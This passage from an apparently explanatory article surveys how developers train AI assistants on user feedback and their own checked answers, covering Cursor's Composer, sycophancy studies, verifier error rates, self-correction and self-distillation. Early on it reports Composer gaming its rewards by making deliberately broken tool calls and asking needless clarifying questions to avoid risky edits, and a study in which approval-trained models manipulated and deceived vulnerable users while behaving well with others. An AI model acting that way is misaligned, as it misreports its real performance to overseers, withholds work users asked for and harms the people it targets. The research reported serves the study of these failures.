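In March 2026 Cursor described similar training for Composer, which carries out whole coding tasks. Software in the editor records what users do with the model's work, and Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. It then updates the weights, runs tests to catch regressions and releases the new version. The whole cycle takes about five hours, so the feedback is on the current model or one very close to it. Feedback on an older version can push the new one too far in a direction that no longer helps.

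In live A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. These are probably the most relevant results for a developer with heavy traffic, since they come from real users. But Jackson and colleagues give no base rates or margins of error, and they don't compare the result with the same amount of extra training on simulated tasks, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from user data.

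Composer also found two ways to avoid bad rewards:

- **Broken tool calls.** Composer works by calling tools, for instance to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, so that the failure never counted. Cursor fixed this by treating broken calls as negative examples.
- **Needless questions.** Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it couldn't lose anything on code it didn't write. It learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky, and its rate of editing fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function to stop it.

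Both hacks follow from the arithmetic that worked well for Tab. If the reward were 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, an edit with a 30% chance of success would have an expected reward of −0.4, and avoiding the edit would have a reward of 0. Making no suggestion is often right for an autocomplete tool, but someone who has asked for a bug fix wants an attempt.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and there may be nothing outside the benchmark to expose it. Real users are trying to get something done, so they notice when the model stops being useful, and each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition.

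The argument is fairly convincing for failures that users can see. A programmer will notice an assistant that keeps asking questions and never edits anything. Even so, Cursor caught that hack by watching the editing rate, which it could also have done in a simulation. If success is measured by whether edits persist, a subtle bug that stays in the code for months would count as a success.

Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring rarer but clearer feedback, because users will be judging a finished result. Training on that feedback still requires interpreting it correctly. Kongsilp tested this with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that shopped in a simulated online store for users who knew whether each purchase was right. A separate model used their reactions to choose which attempts to train on each night. One version of this second model misclassified polite farewells, such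 as "thank you so much for trying to help me", as praise. Three of the five runs with that version fell to scores of 0 to 3 out of 100 after one night and never recovered.

Kongsilp then built a stricter reader that first asked whether the user had given a clear verdict at all. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 that the model reached when it trained on true outcomes. (The same four had sunk to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although very few of their lessons were wrong. Kongsilp doesn't know why.)

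### Why approval differs from accuracy

Users can understand an answer and still reward a wrong one because it is agreeable. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed people's choices between pairs of answers in Anthropic's helpfulness data and estimated how 23 features of the answers affected those choices. Other things being equal, an answer was somewhat more likely to be chosen if it matched the user's beliefs, and also more likely to be chosen if it was truthful. Training on such choices therefore encourages both agreement and truthfulness, which conflict when the user is mistaken.

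In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning with simulated users to optimize models strongly for approval alone. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive the users for better feedback. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else, so a developer checking a random sample of conversations could easily miss the manipulation. The researchers chose settings where such tactics would be rewarded, so the experiment shows that the problem can occur but not how often it does. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 was a milder case in a real product.

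More recent studies have asked people to rate flattering models directly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In a 2025 version of the paper, participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted the model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

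Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also measured accuracy. They gave GPT-5.4-mini different standing instructions and had a simulated user repeatedly push it towards wrong answers. When told to put accuracy before agreement, the model still answered 81.9% of questions correctly at the end, compared with 59.6% when given no special instructions and 8.7% when told to agree. All the versions scored about the same on neutral questions, where the user didn't push.

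Two hundred people then discussed policy questions with one version each. On five-point scales, they rated the accuracy-first version 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, and the model with no special instructions 4.41 and 4.26. A developer choosing between the two by user ratings would have picked the one that gave in more easily. But Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and ratings on different tasks, so they did not show that anyone preferred a wrong answer to a right one. The accuracy-first version may also have been blunter, and people may have disliked that more than its disagreement.

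People seem to want only so much flattery. Naveed and Fain's openly sycophantic versions got no better ratings than the ordinary model, which was already quite agreeable. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), ratings rose as replies went from critical to affirming, then fell once they became openly sycophantic.

The bias toward agreeing with users in existing preference data also looks smaller than is usually claimed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) separates cases where agreeing with the user was right from cases where it was wrong. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers, the more agreeable answer won 28.4% of the time and the less agreeable one 19.8%. The rest were ties. Much of this gap came from cases where the user was right, but it grew to 23.4 points when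 users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. In Community Alignment, a dataset from recruited annotators in five countries, the gap for such claims was slightly negative. Chatbot Arena's voters are more like the users of a deployed assistant, which is a reason to worry more about training on users than about training on annotators.

Learning from complaints avoids some of this, since users who complain usually name a specific fault. But self-distillation from user replies relies on how the model reacts to being contradicted, and Naveed and Fain's results suggest that an ordinary model often gives in when it shouldn't. Suppose the assistant correctly names Ramaphosa, and a user insists that the president is still Zuma. If the model assigns "Ramaphosa" a lower probability after reading this reply, training will make the right answer less likely for the next person who asks. Hostile users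 can also manipulate any feedback channel, and Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot by itself distinguish malicious replies from honest ones.

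## Choosing and testing a verifier

A program that checks a president's name against a current list gives the same result even when a user insists on the wrong name. Few answers can be checked against such a list. For the rest, the developer has to choose a weaker verifier and find out how often it is wrong.

### The main types

The table runs roughly from the verifiers that depend least on the assistant to those that depend on it most.

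| Verifier | Suits | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Running code or tests | Programs, sums, rules about format | Passes a bug that no test covers |
| Comparing with documents or records | Facts, company policy, whether a refund went through | The document is out of date, or the search finds the wrong one |
| A separately trained verifier | Tasks with many labelled examples, such as maths problems | Misses kinds of error that were rare in its training |
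| Another model as judge | Open-ended writing, tone, summaries | Shares the assistant's mistakes, or rewards style |
| The model judging itself | Answers that must meet explicit conditions, facts it has partly learned | Approves its own misconceptions |

A developer can combine verifiers. When a customer asks about a refund, a program can check the refund database while an LLM judge grades the tone, perhaps with a rubric (a written list of criteria).

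This order is only rough. Tests written by the assistant may contain the same misunderstanding as its code. A judge model from another company may have learned the same mistakes from the same web pages. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that a system can use tools that run code or retrieve documents for validation, but that it can also exploit or overfit its validators.

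### When checking is easier than answering

An internal check helps only if the model judges answers better than it writes them. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. In a logic puzzle, for example, finding values that satisfy 50 conditions at once may take a long search, but checking a proposed solution takes 50 short steps. Facts can be easier to check for a different reason. To name South Africa's president, a model must produce one name out of thousands, but to say whether the president is Ramaphosa, it only needs to recognise the name.

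Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied when the gap exists for facts. They taught eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, 150 invented facts such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The training text contained only paraphrases of each fact. After each pass through it, they tested whether a model could state the fact, confirm it and reject a false version. The gap came and went:

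- **While learning a fact**, the models could confirm it before they could state it. With more training most of them did both well and the gap closed.
- **After further training on unrelated facts**, they quickly lost the ability to state the old ones but lost the ability to confirm them more slowly, so the gap reopened.
- **After an update that changed the answer**, they stated the new answer but confirmed both the new one and the old one.

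The last result is the most worrying for a deployed assistant. After an update, the assistant may name Ramaphosa as South Africa's president when a user asks, but still approve "Zuma" when the developer uses it as a verifier. People writing about a new president rarely point out that older statements naming the predecessor are now wrong.

Davidson and colleagues found similar patterns in much larger models, using public records that the web covers unevenly. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If those rates held for its own answers, keeping only the scores it approved would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%. The rates probably wouldn't hold, because the researchers supplied the wrong scores, and a model already rates its own wrong answers as plausible. In a test on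 pop charts, the models were worse at rejecting a wrong song if it had held the same position a week earlier or later.

The models never became reliable at both tasks for winning lottery numbers, which get little lasting coverage. They were good at both for recent share prices, so there were few errors for a check to catch. Letting the models reason for longer did not close the gap. An internal fact check therefore helps most with facts that the model has partly learned, but a developer can't tell which facts those are from the answer alone.

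### Self-correction without new information

A developer can try to use the gap without any training, by asking the model to review and revise its answer before the user sees it. This is intrinsic self-correction if the model gets no new information. Early papers reported large gains from self-correction, but Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of them had used oracle labels to decide when the model should stop revising. They ran the test both ways:

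| Model and test | First answer | After one unaided review | With oracle labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 38.1% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 79.5% | 85.5% |

The labels stopped the models from changing answers that were already right. Without the labels, GPT-3.5 made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. The common-sense questions offered several plausible options, and Huang and colleagues think that asking the model to review its answer made it more likely to choose a different one.

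"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" found that some gains from self-correction came from a poor first prompt. In one writing task, putting the full instructions in the first prompt raised the score to 81.8, and a round of self-correction then lowered it to 75.1.

All of these models are now old. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer ones on tasks where they expected a second look to help. Averaged over the models, it helped on every task. The largest gains were on SAT, a puzzle in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Mistral Large rose from 34.6% to 65.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 93.6%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, Haiku changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong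 to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. In Codenames, a game of one-word clues, it replaced its first clue on about 99% of turns and scored slightly worse.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula that explains why accurate models often lose from revising. If a model gets a share *A* of its answers right, repairs a share *R* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *H* of the right ones, then

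change in accuracy = (1 − *A*) × *R* − *A* × *H*

At 90% accuracy there are nine right answers for every wrong one, so *R* has to be more than nine times *H* for accuracy to improve. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy was close to 90% on yes-or-no questions about a passage. It repaired 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones, but it still ended up with fewer right answers, because it repaired 122 and spoiled 159.

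Zhang tested 29 open models. Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on the yes-or-no questions, 10 of 28 on school maths and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B gained the most in maths, rising from 17.4% to 43.0%. Its low first score suggests that some of the failures were cut-off or badly formatted answers. Zhang warns that length limits and the way a program extracts answers can affect such results.

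Revising only the answers that need it would be better. Zhang trained small classifiers to choose which answers to revise, using signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on the yes-or-no questions, accuracy was 80.8% with no revision, 72.3% when the model revised every answer and 86.0% with the classifier. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on causal reasoning, the classifier blocked every useful revision, preventing a gain of 27.6 points. Zhang calls these results exploratory.

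### Correction with tool results

A failed test or a database record gives the model information that it didn't have when it answered. The model then doesn't have to detect its own error, which is the step that fails most often without help. User complaints helped in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' repair tests for the same reason.

Papers often call both procedures self-correction. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that self-correction can improve accuracy, but its benchmark covers intrinsic methods, methods with external feedback and fine-tuned models. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys earlier work and names reliable external feedback and large-scale fine-tuning as conditions under which self-correction succeeds.

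Huang and colleagues' oracle column gives an idea of how much a perfectly reliable verdict helps, even without an explanation. An explanation helps further. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) gave Qwen3-8B correct verdicts on its attempts at hard maths problems. Comments from an untrained copy of the model raised its final accuracy by 5.2 points over only telling it that the solution was wrong, and comments from a trained verifier added another 3.2. A test that reports which input failed may help for the same reason.

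### Training a model to verify

Practice at answering doesn't reliably teach a model to check. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained some copies of Qwen2.5 to solve maths problems and others only to judge their own solutions. Training the judges took four steps, which the researchers repeated:

1. The model writes several answers to each problem.
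2. A program compares them with the reference answer and labels each one right or wrong.
3. The researchers drop problems that the model never solves and keep equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so that always giving the same verdict earns nothing extra.
4. The model judges the remaining answers without seeing the labels and earns a reward for each correct verdict.

They then tested both kinds of copy on six sets of maths problems, and on judging solutions by a different model.

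| Model size | Problems solved after answer training | Problems solved after verification training | Correct verdicts before training | Correct verdicts after answer training | Correct verdicts after verification training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

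The models trained only to judge answers solved about as many problems as those trained to solve them. At 7 billion parameters, the model trained to judge did so with about a quarter of the text. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to verify improves answering but that learning to answer doesn't improve verifying. The second claim holds for the two smaller models. In the largest, answer training improved the verdicts by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 from verification training, so the asymmetry may fade with size. Alternating the two kinds of training gave the best average at 1.5 billion parameters (22.7%) and at 7 billion (40.3%).

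There is a similar result for safety. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, found that standard safety training made two open models' answers safer without making the models better at telling which answers were safe. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, got steadily worse at it. (The labels came from another model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, and may contain errors of their own.)

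An assistant can't tell from a verdict alone what to fix. Wu and Raghunathan trained a verifier to explain the flaw as well, relying on the fact that a model finds mistakes more easily when it has the correct solution. One copy of Qwen3-8B, the teacher, receives the problem, a failed attempt and the reference solution, while a second copy receives only the problem and the attempt. Training moves the second copy's verdicts and comments towards the teacher's, much like rescoring answers after a user objects, and also rewards the second copy for correct verdicts. Once trained, the second copy works without reference solutions.

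The verifier was tested on problems that Qwen3-8B solved less than 20% of the time ("hard") or never solved in 32 attempts ("hardest"). The assistant wrote a solution, then revised it in response to the verifier's comments for up to 20 rounds.

| Problems | No verifier | Untrained verifier | Trained verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, hard | 11.5% | 11.4% | 42.4% |
| Science, hardest | 1.5% | 2.1% | 21.0% |

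The gains were smaller in maths. On the hard problems, accuracy reached 27.4% with the trained verifier, compared with 20.6% with the untrained one. On the hardest problems, the trained verifier brought accuracy to 5.5%. A trained verifier with 4 billion parameters did almost as well, at 26.4% on the hard problems. Rewarding the verifier for correct verdicts without also training its comments helped only a little.

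Wu and Raghunathan then trained the assistant itself inside this loop, starting from a copy that ordinary reinforcement learning could no longer improve. Its accuracy before any feedback rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard maths problems. This is probably the most useful result for a developer, because the released model keeps the gain without needing a verifier.

Both methods still need outside information during training, in the form of reference answers or solutions. Their demonstrated gains are in maths and science, where such answers exist.

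### From error rates to accepted answers

Two rates describe a verifier: the share of wrong answers it catches, *c*, and the share of right answers it rejects, *f*. If a share *w* of all answers is wrong, then

errors among accepted answers = *w*(1 − *c*) ÷ [*w*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose the hypothetical assistant, which gives a million answers a month, gets a verifier that catches 80% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. The developer might also require three approvals instead of one.

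| Rule | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Errors among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 100,000 | 900,000 | 10% |
| One approval | 20,000 | 810,000 | 2.4% |
| Three approvals that always agree | 20,000 | 810,000 | 2.4% |
| Three approvals with a correlation of 0.3 | about 5,000 | about 713,000 | 0.7% |
| Three independent approvals | 800 | 656,100 | 0.12% |

Requiring three independent approvals lets through only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of wrong answers, but it also discards 243,900 right ones. That may be acceptable for choosing training examples from a large supply, but it would be a poor way to decide which replies users see.

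Three votes from one model are partly correlated, because some of its mistakes vary between readings and others repeat. If the verifier misses a slip in a long calculation, it may well catch it on a second reading, since each reading is slightly different. But it will approve an outdated fact every time. If one in ten wrong answers always passes, 10,000 of the assistant's 100,000 wrong answers will be approved no matter how many votes are taken.

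*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) turns this into a formula by giving each wrong answer its own chance of passing the verifier. The wrong answers that pass the first vote tend to be the ones most likely to pass the second, so each vote removes a smaller share of them than the one before. (The 0.7% in the table comes from applying Han's formula to both right and wrong answers.) Extra votes can even lower the share of accepted answers that are right, if few right answers pass every time. In one of Han's simulated cases, that share peaked at 78.7% with five approvals and fell to 62.3% with twenty.

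### How much models' errors overlap

Using different models doesn't make the votes independent either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of effective votes:

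effective votes = *k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × correlation] = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding more judges with the same correlation could never make the panel equivalent to more than about 2.6 independent votes. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never have all been wrong together. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the panel's errors are debatable. But the panel was also equivalent to only about two independent votes when it compared pairs of chatbot answers.

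In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option, so the vote couldn't recover the correct answer.

Even an automatic answer checker repeats its mistakes. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined groups of eight answers that Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote to the same maths question, as in a common form of reinforcement learning. The checker's errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, which makes eight verdicts worth about 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was strongest for answers that are hard to parse, such as fractions and square roots. Sampling more answers doesn't help if the checker misreads the same fraction each time.

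Voting still works well against slips. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 solved 76.7% of school maths problems with one answer and 88.2% with the majority of nine. A debate between copies of the model, using the same number of answers, reached 83.0%. To catch misconceptions that models share, Han recommends a verifier from another model family or one with another source of evidence. Kohli's results suggest that a different family is often not enough, so I would pay for a document search or a test run before another judge.

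A developer can also get better verification from one model by asking it narrower questions. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, split verification into two steps. The model first goes through a solution in larger and smaller pieces and lists possible errors. It then examines each one separately, several times, and rejects the solution if it confirms at least one error that is real and serious enough to invalidate it.

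They compared this two-step method with voting on whole solutions, using gpt-oss-120b and allowing each method to reject at most 5% of valid solutions. On problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, voting caught 38.4% of invalid solutions and the two-step method caught 70.4%, or 89.6% after training for the second step. On research-level problems, voting caught 35.9% and the two-step method caught 58.0%, or 62.3% after training. The difference matters most when valid solutions are rare. If one solution in 20 is valid, then at the Putnam rates an expert would have to read about 13 accepted solutions to find a valid one after voting, and about three after the trained method.

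### Testing a verifier

The developer can estimate both rates by having experts label a random sample of answers and then running the verifier on the same sample. In the example, 1,000 answers would include about 100 wrong ones. If the verifier caught 80 of those, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 72% and 88%, and the error rate among accepted answers between about 1.5% and 3.3%. Labelling more wrong answers narrows these ranges. Checking a random sample of accepted answers estimates their error rate directly.

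Many verifiers give a score, such as the share of votes to reject, and the developer chooses the cut-off. The fairest way to compare verifiers is to let each reject the same share of right answers and then measure how many wrong answers it catches, as Nie, Ye and colleagues did. They set their cut-offs on the same problems they used for the results, which tends to make a method look better than it is. A developer should choose the cut-off on one labelled sample and measure the rejection rates on another.

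Planted errors, like those in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' repair tests, take less labeling work because the developer already knows which answers are wrong. Mixing in unaltered answers also shows how often the verifier rejects correct ones. Chen and colleagues used planted errors to test whether a model notices mistakes partway through a solution. They had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems, then asked their models to finish the solutions. Models trained to verify answers recovered far more often than those trained to produce them.

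Planted errors help find the kinds of mistake a verifier misses, such as swapped dates or dropped conditions, but they can make an internal check look much better than it is. Han cites a 2025 test by Ken Tsui in which 14 open models missed, on average, 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves, but caught the same errors when someone else presented them. The final estimate of how well a check works should therefore come from mistakes the assistant actually made.

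The developer can use those same mistakes to test whether repeated votes are worth running. The developer runs the verifier twice on each wrong answer and counts how often a single run approves and how often both do. If a single run approves 20% of wrong answers, two independent runs would both approve 4%, and two runs that always agree would both approve 20%. If both runs approve 8.8%, the correlation between them is (0.088 − 0.04) ÷ (0.20 − 0.04) = 0.3, the value used in the table.

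## Making training data from the model's own checked answers

A developer who has tested a verifier can use it to turn the assistant's own answers into training data. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose questions from areas where the assistant is weak, such as a topic that draws many complaints.
2. Have the current model write several answers to each question.
3. Run the verifier and discard the answers it rejects.
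4. Fine-tune the model on the rest.

A model can learn from its own text this way because its answers vary. If it solves a problem three times in ten and trains only on the three good solutions, it should solve that problem, and similar ones, more often.

The method goes back to Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*. They had GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, write out its reasoning on 9,741 multiple-choice questions about everyday life. A program kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, and the researchers fine-tuned the original model on it. The improved model then answered the questions again to produce the next training set. When the model got a question wrong, they showed it the right answer, asked for reasoning that led there, and trained on that reasoning as if there had been no hint. (A user who replies "No, it's Ramaphosa" supplies the same kind of hint.)

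GPT-J reached 72.5%, which was 12.5 points better than the same model fine-tuned to answer without reasoning and close to the 73.0% of a model 30 times larger. But STaR needs an answer key, which developers rarely have for their users' questions. STaR also checks only the final answer, so with five options per question, bad reasoning that ends in a guess passes one time in five.

### Self-Verified Distillation

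Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, replaced the answer key with the model's own verdicts. They took questions in mathematics, science and coding from a public collection and threw away the answers that came with them. For each question, the model writes *n* answers and puts each one through three checks:

- **Cycle consistency.** The model sees only the answer and guesses what the question was. It then compares its guess with the real question. This catches answers that drift off the subject.
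- **Factuality.** The model looks for false claims, miscalculations and faulty logic. The prompt tells it to lean towards accepting when unsure.
- **Correctness.** The model works out its own solution and accepts the answer only if it is complete and at least 95% correct.

The model runs each check *v* times, and a single rejection rules out the answer. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the first accepted answer to each question.

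In the main experiments *n* was 8 and *v* was 5, so an answer needed 15 approvals in a row. Many good answers fail such a test. If each verdict independently approved a right answer 95% of the time, only 46% of right answers would pass. But with eight right answers to a question, at least one would pass more than 99% of the time. A larger *n* therefore makes up for the good answers lost by raising *v*.

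Lee and Liang report that Qwen3-4B gained 16.7 points in mathematics, 11.1 in science and 8.3 in coding. Each figure is the sum of the gains on two tests, so the average gains per test are 8.4, 5.6 and 4.2 points.

| Test | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 9.7 → 12.7 | 59.3 → 69.3 | 62.0 → 64.7 |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 6.7 → 10.0 | 39.3 → 46.0 | 42.3 → 48.7 |
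| GPQA Diamond (science) | 16.7 → 26.4 | 50.8 → 60.4 | 61.1 → 63.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 12.3 → 11.4 | 8.5 → 10.0 | 8.7 → 12.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (coding) | 9.0 → 11.3 | 45.1 → 49.0 | 38.6 → 42.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (coding) | 10.1 → 11.9 | 37.5 → 41.9 | 32.4 → 38.2 |

The smallest model gained less in mathematics and coding and got slightly worse on Humanity's Last Exam. Its large gain on GPQA Diamond probably doesn't mean it got better at science. Guessing on that four-option test would score 25%. The model started below that, perhaps because it often failed to give a usable answer, and ended at about that level. Oddly, the 8B model started below the 4B model on both coding tests, and some of its gain may also come from finishing answers properly.

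Lee and Liang varied *n* and *v* for Qwen3-4B to see how much the filtering mattered. The table gives the combined change over each pair of tests.

| Answers per question | Repeats of each check | Mathematics | Science | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | +4.7 | +6.5 | −3.2 |
| 1 | 1 | +6.4 | +7.4 | +3.2 |
| 1 | 3 | +7.1 | +7.6 | +8.1 |
| 1 | 5 | +3.0 | +5.2 | +7.9 |
| 8 | 1 | +7.1 | +5.3 | +2.8 |
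| 8 | 3 | +8.1 | +5.5 | +7.1 |
| 8 | 5 | +16.7 | +11.1 | +8.3 |

Training on unfiltered data hurt performance only in coding. In the other two subjects, the model improved without any checks, so filtering explains only part of those gains. The best setting also did suspiciously better than similar settings. Going from three repeats to five doubled the gain in mathematics, mostly because of an 8.3-point difference on AIME 2026, which has only 30 problems. In coding, one answer with three repeats did almost as well as the full procedure and needed at most 13 model calls per question instead of 168.

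Simply asking the model five times whether each answer was correct gave an average gain of 4.9 points in mathematics, compared with 8.4 for the three checks. Lee and Liang attribute the difference to how the checks divide up the work. But the three checks required 15 approvals rather than five, and this extra strictness may explain some of the difference. Training on every accepted answer instead of only the first also gave a gain of 4.9 points, perhaps because easy questions with many accepted answers took up too much of the data.

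The developer does all this checking only once, when making the training data. Lee and Liang ran the same checks on the answers of a model without this training each time it was used, which took up to 168 calls per problem. The trained models needed one call and did better in five of six comparisons.

None of the three checks uses outside information, so an answer naming Jacob Zuma as South Africa's president could still pass them all. It would pass the cycle check because the question is easy to infer from the answer.

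### How many accepted answers are right

The example verifier in the previous section caught 80% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of right ones. On ordinary traffic, where 90% of answers were right, it left an error rate of 2.4%. A developer making training data would use it on hard questions instead. Suppose the model answers these correctly 30% of the time and writes 1,000 answers:

- Right answers accepted: 90% of 300 = 270.
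- Wrong answers accepted: 20% of 700 = 140.
- Share of accepted answers that are right: 270 ÷ 410 = 66%.

A third of the training data is now wrong, even though the verifier is as good as before. For 95% of the data to be right, a verifier that passes 90% of right answers would have to pass no more than about 2% of wrong ones.

Requiring three approvals would raise the share to 97.5% if the verdicts were independent and to about 87% if they had a correlation of 0.3. If the verdicts always agreed, the share would stay at 66%.

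Writing more answers to each question can make the data worse. Suppose the 30% average comes from the model always solving 30% of the questions and never solving the rest. If it writes eight answers to each question and the developer keeps the first accepted one, the verifier will accept at least one wrong answer to 83% of the questions the model can't solve (treating its verdicts as independent). Only 34% of the training data will be right. Requiring five of the eight answers to pass would remove 99% of the questions the model can't solve. But it would also remove about four in five of the questions that the model gets right 30% of the time, and the model could probably learn the most from those.

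Even a dataset with no wrong answers may be unsafe, because Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026 that training data that passes safety screening can still make a model misaligned.

### Why unfiltered answers sometimes help

Training a model on its own unchecked answers can work very well, so errors in the data are not all that matters. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-30B-Instruct write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems. They removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, ran no tests, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. Its score on LiveCodeBench v6 rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. Five other models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, gained between 2.1 and 7.5 points.

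The method depends on how the model samples its answers. A language model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, which a setting called temperature adjusts. At temperature *T*, a token with probability *p* gets a weight of *p* to the power 1/*T*, so a temperature above 1 narrows the gap between likely and unlikely tokens. The developer can also exclude unlikely tokens. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the researchers used a temperature of 1.6 and allowed at most the 20 most likely tokens at each step.

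Zhang and colleagues explain the gain by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At some positions, such as where the code must name a variable already in use, only one token is right, but many wrong ones each have a small probability. At others, such as the start of a function, several continuations would work. Training on samples without the unlikely tokens teaches the model to avoid them, while the high temperature keeps the good alternatives available. In a small simulation, training raised the probability of the right token at the first kind of position from 75% to 94.8%. At those rates, the model would get three such tokens in a row right 42% of the time before training and 85% after.

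Adjusting the sampling of the untrained model can't do both jobs at once, and the best score from this method was 43.5%. Training on samples drawn at a temperature of 2.0 with no cut-off brought the model to 48.1%, even though about 62% of those samples contained no usable code and some turned into multilingual gibberish. Correct solutions therefore can't be the main source of the gain.

Lee and Liang's unfiltered coding data may have done harm because they sampled it differently. They used a temperature of 0.8 and excluded only the least likely tokens, which together made up 5% of the probability. These settings reshape the model much less in this way. Sampling probably isn't the whole explanation, since Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.5 points at the same temperature in Zhang and colleagues' study, though with a stricter cut-off.

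The models and training also differed. Zhang and colleagues' largest gains came from models that answer without long reasoning, while the Qwen models that reason first gained only 2.1 and 3.3 points. Lee and Liang's Qwen3-4B also wrote out its reasoning, but they trained it for 4,000 steps at four times the peak learning rate of Zhang and colleagues' reasoning models, which trained for 300 steps. It therefore had more opportunity to learn from bad answers. Training one model on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same samples, with Zhang and colleagues' settings, would show whether checking adds anything to their method.

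Zhang and colleagues' *Simple Self-Distillation* also made some models worse at tasks outside competitive programming. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 47.5% to 31.7% on a test of shell scripting, and Llama-3.1-8B often answered mathematics questions with a block of code instead of a number. The two 30-billion-parameter models stayed within about two points of their starting scores on other tests.

It is also unlikely to correct a false belief. If the model assigns "Zuma" a higher probability than "Ramaphosa", a higher temperature narrows the gap but leaves Zuma ahead, so the training data will still name him more often. Even in mathematics, the errors that seem harmless may be mild. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model could learn from unverified worked solutions. But the wrong solutions were for problems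 that the expert model had solved at least once, so they were probably near misses.

### Problems the model almost never solves

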